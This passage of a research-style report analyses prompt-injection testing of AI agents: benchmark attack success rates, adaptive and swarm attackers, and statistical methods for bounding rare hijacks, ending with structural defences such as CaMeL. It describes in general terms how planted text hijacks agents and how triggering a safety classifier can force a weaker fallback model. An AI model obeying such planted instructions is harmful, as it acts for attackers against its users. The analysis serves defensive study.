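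In coding tests, attack success rates have not fallen steadily from one model to the next. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed against Opus 4.6, while 7.03% succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8. The success rate against its successor, Opus 5, was 0.56% in July and 2.68% in September, although Anthropic used the same scenarios and the same kind of attacker both times.

### When an older model answers

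Opus 5's coding result probably jumped because of a safeguard against a different danger. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When one is triggered, an older model can answer instead. The September tests were the first to include these switches between models, and coding tasks often trigger the cyber classifier. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1.

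The 9.26% figure for Fable 5.1 therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those succeeded. The browser test showed a similar pattern. The agent switched to an older model in about 16% of attempts, but those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of attempts with a switch and 0.9% of those without one. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, switching made no difference.

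This switch complicates any forecast based on the newest model's resistance, because attackers may be able to choose which model they attack. Someone who knows that text about hacking triggers the switch could add such text to a page. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact, so the problem may be temporary.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In July, Opus 5 seemed slightly harder to hijack during computer use without extended reasoning (0.39%) than with it (0.54%). Gray Swan later discovered that the runs labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it, because the default had changed. The corrected figures in September were 3.57% without reasoning and 0.18% with it. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money could therefore be using an agent about 20 times easier to hijack than the one in the headline result.

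### What other developers publish

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic reported results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and in several of these areas showed how attackers' success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test that used known attacks on connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models contained no prompt injection results. Meta used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. The comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so it may not reflect OpenAI's and Google's current practice.

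Anthropic still covers the subject in its later system cards, including the one for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. Cheaper models seem to be improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports large gains for Claude Haiku 5.5.

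Opus 5.5 got worse at resisting one kind of attack. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that it is more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own requests. For example, a user might paste in an email from a stranger and ask for a reply. The tags around the email mark it as the user's words, so nothing outside the email's text shows the model that a stranger wrote it. Most tests of web agents plant their attacks in web pages, so they would miss a weakness like this.

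Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark provides the best available comparison between developers. It replays attacks from the company's competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and in September it published results for one with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table shows ASR@15, the attack success rate when an attacker gets 15 attempts at each scenario.

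| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not tested | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July), Claude Fable 5 (September) | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Not given |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | Not given |
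| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | Not given |

OpenAI's more capable model barely improved on its predecessor on this measure, while Anthropic cut its rate by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate for 15 attempts on Opus 5. In September, most models from other developers scored between 24% and 53%. A forecast for web agents in general will therefore differ from a forecast for the best one available.

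The comparison isn't neutral, since Anthropic chose to publish it and helped build the benchmark. But other developers, including OpenAI and Meta, also took part in the competition behind it. The test conditions may have favoured Anthropic's rivals, because Gray Swan tested Claude without its specific defences against prompt injection but reached other models through their public services, which may include such defences.

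Testers also have commercial interests. Gray Swan sells red-teaming to the developers whose models it ranks, and PromptArmor, the company behind FrontierBreach, sells security. Security companies gain customers when agents look vulnerable, just as developers gain them when agents look safe. The most trustworthy results go against the publisher's interest, such as the high attack success rates in Anthropic's own coding tests.

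### Attackers who adapt

The biggest reason tests disagree is how hard the attacker tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated optimisation and human red-teamers to adapt the attacks to each defence. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

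Chen and colleagues' browser test shows the same effect on a recent model. Claude Sonnet 5, which has the best browser results of any model in Anthropic's tables, fell for 2.05% of attacks that the researchers replayed unchanged. When their program could revise each attack up to 64 times, it succeeded 30.66% of the time. Some of this fifteenfold increase comes from having more attempts. Even so, a defender who saw only the 2.05% figure would badly underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

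In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Original Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
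| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when a stronger attacker replaced the original one, with no change to the model. Opus 5 looked considerably more secure than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker but considerably less secure against the stronger one, so a ranking based on one attacker may not hold for another.

The last column also shows why it matters whether a test counts attempts or scenarios. Probes stopped about four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have hijacked Opus 5, but in each of the 40 scenarios, at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded. Probes therefore help a great deal if an attacker gets only one try, but in this test they didn't secure any scenario against an attacker who can try 200 times without being noticed.

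Fable 5.1 was the one encouraging exception. It answered 2,826 requests itself during this test, and the stronger attacker hijacked none of them. All of the successes against it came through an older model. The newest models may resist the kind of attack that defeated Opus 5, or Shade may just not have learned how to attack them yet, since Gray Swan had trained its original version against earlier Claude models.

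Anthropic calls the stronger Shade a stress test and says its assumptions are highly permissive, because Shade practises on the exact scenarios in which Anthropic then measures it. A criminal doesn't know what is in a victim's inbox or what the victim will ask the agent to do. But anyone can subscribe to the same popular agent that victims use, build a fake inbox and practise on common tasks such as paying an invoice. This requires no inside knowledge, though it costs money and may get the attacker's account banned.

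For agents that handle little money, static test results are probably closer to today's risk. Google found few signs that criminals were using advanced methods, and static tests roughly simulate an attacker who copies an old attack from the internet. Adaptive test results are a better guide for agents with access to company bank accounts, because the possible reward would justify a lot of practice.

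### What the attacker wants

Tests also differ in what they count as harm. In Chen and colleagues' study, the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 5 after adaptation was 30.66% for all goals but 7.90% for state-changing ones, such as sending, buying or deleting something. Models may be more careful about these actions than about including a false statement in a summary. The lower figure applies to fraudulent payments, but it understates the danger to private data, because an agent can leak information just by opening links.

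Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work. For one agent sorting email, the harmful action was marking a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline. Such an action gives the model less reason for suspicion than an unexpected demand for a password. The most dangerous attack on an agent that pays invoices is probably of this kind, since a false invoice looks much like a real one. Tests that use only bizarre requests will make such an agent look safer than it is.

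Anthropic checked the successful attacks in its September browser test by hand and found that they all occurred in low-severity scenarios. If that pattern holds, the per-attempt success rates overstate the expected loss.

### Browsers, code and desktops

Saban's benchmark ran 793 browser episodes. None of its 140 browser attacks succeeded, while attacks in coding succeeded up to 100% of the time, which seemed to show that browsing is safe and coding is dangerous.

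Other tests had the opposite result. In Gray Swan's competition, coding agents were the hardest to hijack. Attacks on them succeeded in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 4.82% for tool use. In Anthropic's July tests, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts in the browser and 7.03% in coding. On Gray Swan's September benchmark, Fable 5.1 had an ASR@15 of 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use.

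These results are compatible because each test combines a kind of task with a particular attacker. Coding looked safe against the original Shade and very unsafe against the stronger one. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios may have been easier because they resembled safety training data. No kind of agent has been the safest in every test, so Saban's 0 out of 140 is evidence about those particular attacks rather than browsers in general.

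### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark stops being useful when nearly every attack in it fails. Anthropic stopped reporting Agent Red Teaming (ART), an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in 2026 because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases and its results no longer distinguished between them.

An agent's score can look excellent or alarming depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant of the models compared at the time, and some rivals reached 92%.

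Measured risk jumps when testers replace a benchmark with a harder one. Opus 5's ASR@15 rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between July and September 2026 after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks. The stronger version of Shade, which Anthropic will use as its main coding test from now on, raised the figure for the same model much more. A plot of the latest published number for each new release would therefore fall, jump and fall again, even if the models improved steadily.

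Anthropic also leaves out of its comparison any model that was a target in the competition that produced the attacks. Participants tailored their attacks to those models, so the attacks work unusually well on them. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes older models from the results and means that every remaining model faces attacks designed for other models.

Results from different versions of a test can be linked through a model that appears in both, much as statisticians link price indexes when the basket of goods changes. Opus 5 appears in both versions of the Gray Swan benchmark. Its ASR@15 was 0.36 times that of Opus 4.8 in July, and Fable 5.1's was 0.21 times that of Opus 5 in September. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.076, which suggests that the rate fell by a factor of 13 between Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5.1 in September. The same calculation for the browser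 tests without safeguards gives a factor of about seven.

These are large improvements for three months. But linking assumes that the ratio between two models' ASRs stays about the same for every attacker, and it may not. Fable 5.1's coding ASR was 3.5 times that of Opus 5 against the original Shade, but 0.63 times against the stronger version. The factors of 13 and seven therefore describe progress against attacks that were already known. To measure progress against new attacks, testers would have to give fresh attackers the same time and budget against each new release, and run them against the older models as well.

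## From test results to risk in use

The hypothetical agent described earlier faces 1,000 attacks a day, or 365,000 a year. Anthropic's July browser test of Claude Opus 5 contained 1,290 attacks. To estimate a year's risk from that test, a forecaster has to infer failure rates too low for the test to reveal and predict what happens when attackers try more often than the testers did. Several statistical methods can do this, and some have performed well in trials, but all of them assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test.

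### When no attack succeeds

Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of the 129 scenarios. The true failure rate could still be well above zero, because an agent that fails in 1% of such scenarios has a 27% chance of getting through all 129 without a failure.

Suppose each scenario has the same probability p of ending in a hijack, independently of the others. The probability of no hijacks in n scenarios is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has shrunk to 5%:

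(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 129 scenarios, the bound is 2.30%. If the true hijack rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 tests of that size would end without a hijack.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 = 2.996. The bound is therefore about 3/n, or 2.33% for 129 scenarios.

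Laplace's original rule gives a best guess of 1/131, or 0.76%, for the chance that the next scenario ends in a hijack. A forecaster who needs one number for the expected-loss formula should use something close to this. Zero would understate the risk, and the 2.3% bound would probably overstate it.

For Saban's 0 out of 140, the same formula gives a bound of 2.12%, but Saban reports 2.60%. Both figures are correct. The 2.12% figure is a one-sided bound, which allows a 5% chance of setting the limit too low. Saban used a Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After zero failures the lower limit is zero, which can't be too high, so the interval amounts to a 97.5% upper bound. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula gives 2.60%, and the shortcut becomes 3.7/n.

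A single disputed result can change the bound more than this choice does. Saban excluded two apparent successes in a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. The raw result was 2 successes in 158 attacks, which gives a one-sided bound of 3.9%. The 140 attacks were also spread over two models. If 70 attacks on one model all failed, the bound for that model would be 4.2%.

Small tests also provide little evidence about which of two good systems is better. In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode, attackers succeeded in one scenario against Claude Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. The upper bounds are 3.6% and 2.3%, so the result is weak evidence that Opus 5 with auto mode is safer.

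### One failure in a million

Reversing the formula gives the number of clean trials needed to support a given limit. For one failure in a million it is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million.

Running 3 million trials is feasible. If each took a minute, 1,000 copies of the agent would finish in about two days. Finding 3 million attacks that differ enough to count as independent is much harder. Chen and colleagues assembled an unusually large collection of 38,675 attacked web pages. If an agent resisted every attack and the trials were independent, the result would support an upper limit of about 1 in 13,000 on the attack success rate.

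Testers may not need to show an attack success rate as low as 1 in a million, because agents encounter attacks in only some of their tasks. The provisional limit for critical actions is 1 in 10 million per task. If 1 task in 10,000 contains an attack, an attack success rate of 1 in 1,000 meets that limit, and about 3,000 independent trials with no successful attacks would support that rate. This holds only while attacks remain that rare.

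### What counts as a trial

For Anthropic's browser test, n is better set at 129, the number of scenarios, than at 1,290, the number of attempts. The ten attempts in each scenario are far from independent, as the clustering of successes without safeguards showed. If an agent has resisted nine attempts in one scenario, it will probably resist the tenth, so the tenth adds little information. Setting n at 1,290 would lower the bound tenfold, to 0.23%, by treating the attempts as independent.

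Treating each scenario as one trial is safer, but the 2.3% is then an upper bound on ASR@10, the share of similar scenarios that this attacker could break within ten attempts.

Even 129 may be too high, because scenarios that contain variations on one attack idea tend to succeed or fail together. If there were only 30 distinct ideas, the bound would be 9.5%. Published results seldom include enough detail to count the ideas.

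The difference is even larger in an experiment by Saban, which used a simple automated attacker that added random strings of text to a prepared injection and kept changing the best one. The attacker made 50 attempts against each of two models and never succeeded. Fifty independent failures would support an upper bound of 5.8% on its success rate. But the attempts covered only ten combinations of task and injection, with five tries at each. If only the combinations count as independent, the bound rises to 26%. Saban claims no more than this, and explicitly leaves open how the models would do against trained attackers or anyone with more than five tries.

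### Repeated attempts

If an attacker can try again after failing, the chance of at least one success grows. When every attempt has the same independent probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table compares this formula with results for Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark come from The Decoder. The rest come from Anthropic's system cards, which report its coding and computer-use tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, run with extended reasoning on and safeguards off.

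| Test | One attempt | Attempts (k) | ASR@k if independent | ASR@k reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 17.7% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 70.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

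The formula gives too high a figure every time, because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If attacks work half the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average success rate is 5%. From that average, the formula predicts that an attack will succeed within ten attempts in 40% of scenarios. But attacks can succeed in only one of the ten, so the true figure is 10%.

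Opus 5's computer-use test was close to this extreme. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. Attempts against Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than one time in six on average, but in 30% of the coding scenarios all 200 attempts failed.

If every attempt on a given scenario has the same chance of success, differences between scenarios can only lower ASR@k below the formula's value. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on ASR@k for an attacker who keeps trying without getting better.

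Not every test shows strong clustering. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tried injections on a small open model and found repeated attempts close to independent, with a dispersion ratio of 1.24, where 1 means full independence. But the experiment used only two attempts per prompt, so the ratio, as usually defined, could not exceed 2 even with complete clustering. A ratio of 1.24 is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it would be with more attempts per prompt.

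### A curve that allows for differences

Calculating ASR@1,000 directly takes 1,000 attempts in every scenario. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SABER, that estimates it from 100 attempts or fewer. SABER was developed for jailbreaks, where each "scenario" is a harmful request, but the mathematics is the same for injections.

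SABER assumes that the success probability θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). When α is small, many requests have a success probability close to zero. A request with probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution, and simplifying for large N, gives the scaling law:

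ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The factor N^(−α) controls how quickly the surviving share shrinks. Ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many survivors when α = 1, and 56% as many when α = 0.25.

To use the method, a tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The most accurate version then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses the curve only to extend it:

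ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across the 12 combinations. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. This was because it treated any request with no successes in 100 attempts as having no chance of success in later ones.

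Nine of SABER's 12 predictions were too low, the worst by 6 points, so its errors tended to make models look safer than they were. The tests also showed that the attack that works better on the first try can work worse after many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered letters was less successful than a trained attacker at first but had overtaken it by 15 attempts, so a comparison based on single attempts would have ranked the two wrongly for a persistent attacker.

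The scaling law gives a rough estimate of Opus 4.5's resistance beyond 100 attempts. The share of cases in which the model resisted attack fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. If the trend continued, attackers would succeed in about 79% of cases with 1,000 attempts and would need about 260,000 attempts to reach 95%.

Predictions fitted to the first few attempts can be badly wrong. A Beta distribution that matches Opus 4.5's results at one and ten attempts predicts 85% at 100 attempts, 22 points above the reported 63%, though much closer than the independence formula's 99%. Ten attempts probably provide too little information about the hardest cases.

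SABER has two other weaknesses for web agents. It needs some successful attacks to extrapolate from, so it can't extend a result like 0 out of 129. Its curve also always approaches 100% as attempts increase, even though some attacks can never work. For example, an attacker can never get money from an agent that has no permission to send it. The curve is therefore more suitable for the model alone than for a system whose software limits what the model can do.

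### Forecasting the worst attack

A test with no failures is still informative if the tester can measure how close each attack came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

The starting point is the elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a 0.01% chance almost always looks safe if the tester tries it only once. Developers can often calculate such small probabilities from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Otherwise, the tester has to run the same query many times and count how often the behaviour appears.

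The forecast, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Higher scores mean riskier queries.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of all queries that score above ψ and a is negative.
3. Extend the line. The riskiest query among n should have a score at which the share is 1/n, so ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

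The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by three quarters. The highest probability should then be about 0.56% in 10,000 queries, 2.1% in 100,000, and 5.4% in a million. The results of a 1,000-query test, with no probability above 0.1%, would thus predict that a million queries include one that works about one time in 18.

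Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

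They also ran a more realistic version in which the model wrote whole answers, and estimated each query's probability of success from at least 100 answers. These forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average. The forecasts were right in three cases out of four about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Besides the riskiest query's chance of success, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one of n different queries succeeds when each is tried once. This is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, where p is each query's chance of success, and it can be high even when no single query is likely to work. If the riskiest query is likely to work, an attacker who finds it can reuse it on many of an agent's users, while many small probabilities mean a small but steady number of separate losses.

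To use the method on a web agent, a developer would rerun each planted page many times and estimate how often the agent obeys it. This would cost more than the original experiments, which used single answers and multiple-choice questions instead of long browser tasks. The forecast also depends on only ten data points, so a different sample of attacks could change it considerably. An error of a factor of 50 is tolerable when the forecast is a thousand times below the limit, but not when it is close to the limit.

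### Failures nobody has seen yet

Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzing, which means testing a program with random inputs to find flaws. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

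Böhme's proposal in *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) comes from ecology. A biologist who samples insects in a rainforest never finds every species, but the rare ones in the sample indicate how many are missing. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the basic estimate:

chance that the next test reveals a new type ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in n tests. The reasoning is simple. Pick any one of the n tests and pretend that it came last. It would have revealed something new only if no other test had revealed the same type, and this is true of exactly f₁ of the n tests.

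Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attempts on an agent and 24 succeed, an attack success rate of 2.4%. Fourteen of the successful attempts used a fake invoice, five a calendar invitation and two an altered image, while three other methods worked once each. Because three methods worked exactly once, the chance that the next attempt succeeds in a new way is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the developer then fixes all six known weaknesses completely, the estimated attack success rate falls to 0.3%.

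A developer can also use ecologists' formulas to estimate what more testing would achieve. The number of undiscovered types is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. In the example, this is 3²/2, or four to five. Another 1,000 attempts would reduce the chance of a new type to about 0.15%. The developer could compare that improvement with the cost of the extra tests.

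The method can also be useful when no test has produced a hijack. A tester can classify every response, including harmless ones such as ignoring the text, warning the user, or opening a link and then stopping. Any hijack would be a new type of response, so the chance of a new type is an upper limit on the chance of a first hijack. If 12 types appeared only once each in 1,000 clean tests, the estimated chance of a new type would be 1.2%. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.3%. The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides responses into types.

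Böhme tested these estimates on six open-source programs, using more than eight months of computing time in total. They were reasonably accurate and improved as testing continued. This is encouraging because the estimates assume random sampling, and the adaptive fuzzer violated that assumption by favouring inputs similar to ones that had already revealed something new. But the test used only one fuzzer, and the estimates were of what that same fuzzer would find later.

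The guarantee can't cover flaws that the fuzzer could never reach. In Böhme's example, a phone app fails only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery. A red team that plants text only in web pages would likewise miss Claude Opus 5.5's weakness to pasted text. Böhme therefore limits the guarantee to attackers whose resources are similar to the tester's or smaller, and whose fuzzer is no more efficient.

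### Attackers who don't sample at random

A criminal who has read the test results will look for something the testers didn't try, so forecasters can't assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, as a pollster can with voters. This objection applies to every method above, and a recent experiment shows how much it matters.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind technical report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes while they search for a working injection. In each of 100 simulated tasks, the attacker could plant text to try to make the target model use a tool unrelated to the task. Most of these actions were harmless and Google's defences outside the model were off, so the results measure a model's resistance to injection, not the chance of a theft.

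Gemini 4 Argon resisted attackers built from three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts in each. A tester who had only those attackers could have reported an exact upper bound of 2.95% on the rate of successful attacks. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. The bound was calculated correctly for the weaker attackers, but the stronger attacker's success rate within 150 attempts was more than four times as high.

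The attackers also seem to have improved as they worked. They had succeeded in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 34% after 320. If each scenario's chance of a successful attack had stayed the same from one attempt to the next, we would expect at most 1 − 0.87^(320/150), or 26%, after 320. Differences between scenarios, as in SABER, could only lower this figure. Some of the gap may be chance, since there were only 100 scenarios, but we would expect such a gap if the attackers learned from their failures.

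Chen and colleagues' browser experiment shows the same effect more clearly. Unchanged injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5. The independence formula predicts 27% after 64 attempts, but the adaptive attacker reached 65.23%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73%, but the adaptive attacker reached only 30.66%. First attempts succeeded four times as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5, but adaptive attacks succeeded less than half as often.

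Attackers can also carry lessons from one scenario to another. Kurakin and colleagues ran their strongest attacker against Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with no stored strategies. The target resisted in 35 of 100 scenarios when the attacker couldn't save anything between them, but in only 5 when it could add each successful strategy to a shared collection. Once an attacker finds a technique that works, the target may therefore fail in many scenarios that looked like independent trials in a test.

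Criminals can also practise on their own copy of an agent and send victims only the attacks that worked, whereas a test result averages over all the attacks that red-teamers try. If 1,000 criminals each have a 0.1% chance of finding a reliable attack, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does, and the others can then copy it. When attacks are shared, the chance that a working one exists and the success rate of the best one matter more than the average success rate.

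Despite these objections, each calculation supports a conclusion about attackers who have no more skill, knowledge or attempts than the tester and who use the same kinds of attack on similar tasks.

| Method | What still holds for an attacker no stronger than the tester | What a stronger attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound and rule of three | After 0 of 129, the attacker would break at most 2.3% of similar scenarios in ten attempts (95% confidence) | The success rate itself, as when 0 of 100 became 13 of 100 |
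| Independence formula | A ceiling on ASR@k, if attempts don't improve | Later attempts work better than earlier ones |
| SABER | An estimate of ASR after more attempts of the same kind | Both α and β, which depend on the attacker as well as the agent |
| Gumbel-tail method | A rough estimate of the best attack in a larger batch from the same source | The source of the attacks |
| Good–Turing estimate | The chance that one more attempt reveals a new type of failure | The types of failure that are within reach |

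Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values would change with the data, and Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt. Neither method corrects for this, so a forecaster has to do so by estimating how likely real attackers are to be stronger than the testers and how much damage they would do.

That estimate can affect the forecast more than the size of the test does. Suppose a forecaster expects attackers like the testers to succeed 0.76% of the time, based on 0 successes in 129 scenarios, and much stronger attackers to succeed 13% of the time. If the stronger attackers have a 20% chance of appearing within a year, the expected success rate is 3.2%, and four fifths of that comes from the stronger attackers. Expanding the test to 1,290 scenarios, still with no successes, would lower the expected rate only to 2.7%.

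Testers can get more from the same effort by using a stronger attacker, because the bound then covers more of the people who might attack, though not for long. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, attackers built from the downloadable models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 broke about 3% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios, compared with 13% when Argon itself was the attacker. Criminals can run downloadable models without a company watching for misuse. Once those models attack as well as Argon does now, a bound measured with a weaker attacker will no longer apply, even if nobody has changed the agent.

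## Defences built into the system around the model

A payment limit holds however clever the planted text is, while a test result becomes unreliable as attackers improve. Suppose a hypothetical invoice-paying agent, the resistant one, is hijacked by 0.1% of the attacks it reads and can send up to $50,000 to anyone. A second, limited agent is hijacked by 10%, but can send at most $200 to a payee its user has never paid before. If attackers always take the maximum, the resistant agent loses an average of $50 per attack and the limited agent loses $20. A payload that hijacks 1,000 copies at once costs $50 million with the resistant agent and $200,000 with the limited one.

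The limit on new payees is a structural defence: ordinary software enforces it whatever the model decides. A developer can add one next month, but nobody can set a date for a model that resists new attacks. When agents become secure enough for a job may therefore depend more on what developers let them do than on how well their models resist injection. But every limit prevents some useful work, and customers may not accept it.

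### How CaMeL works

The best-known structural defence is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who wants an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. CaMeL turns this request into a short program, roughly like this:

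`email = get_last_email()`
`address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", email)`
`send_email(to=address, body="We meet tomorrow")`

It then works as follows:

1. A planning model writes the program after reading only the user's request. It never sees the email, so an attacker can't use the email to change the steps.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It passes untrusted text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address.
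3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the email inherits the email's label, so `address` counts as untrusted.
4. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a piece of ordinary code that checks the labels. A policy for sending email might allow known recipients and ask the user about any others.

If the email contains an instruction to forward every file to a thief, the second model may try to obey, but it has no way to forward anything. At worst, it can return the thief's address as Bob's, which the policy check is meant to catch. Willison had proposed separating the two models in 2023, but his design had no labels, so a thief could still have received Bob's reminder.

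*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the steps in its plan, and the plan depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new one. Parameterised queries protect databases in a similar way. The policies also protect the data that goes into each action, but this protection is only as good as the policies people write.

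### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) attributes many of the failures to policies that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. A revised version of the CaMeL paper reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

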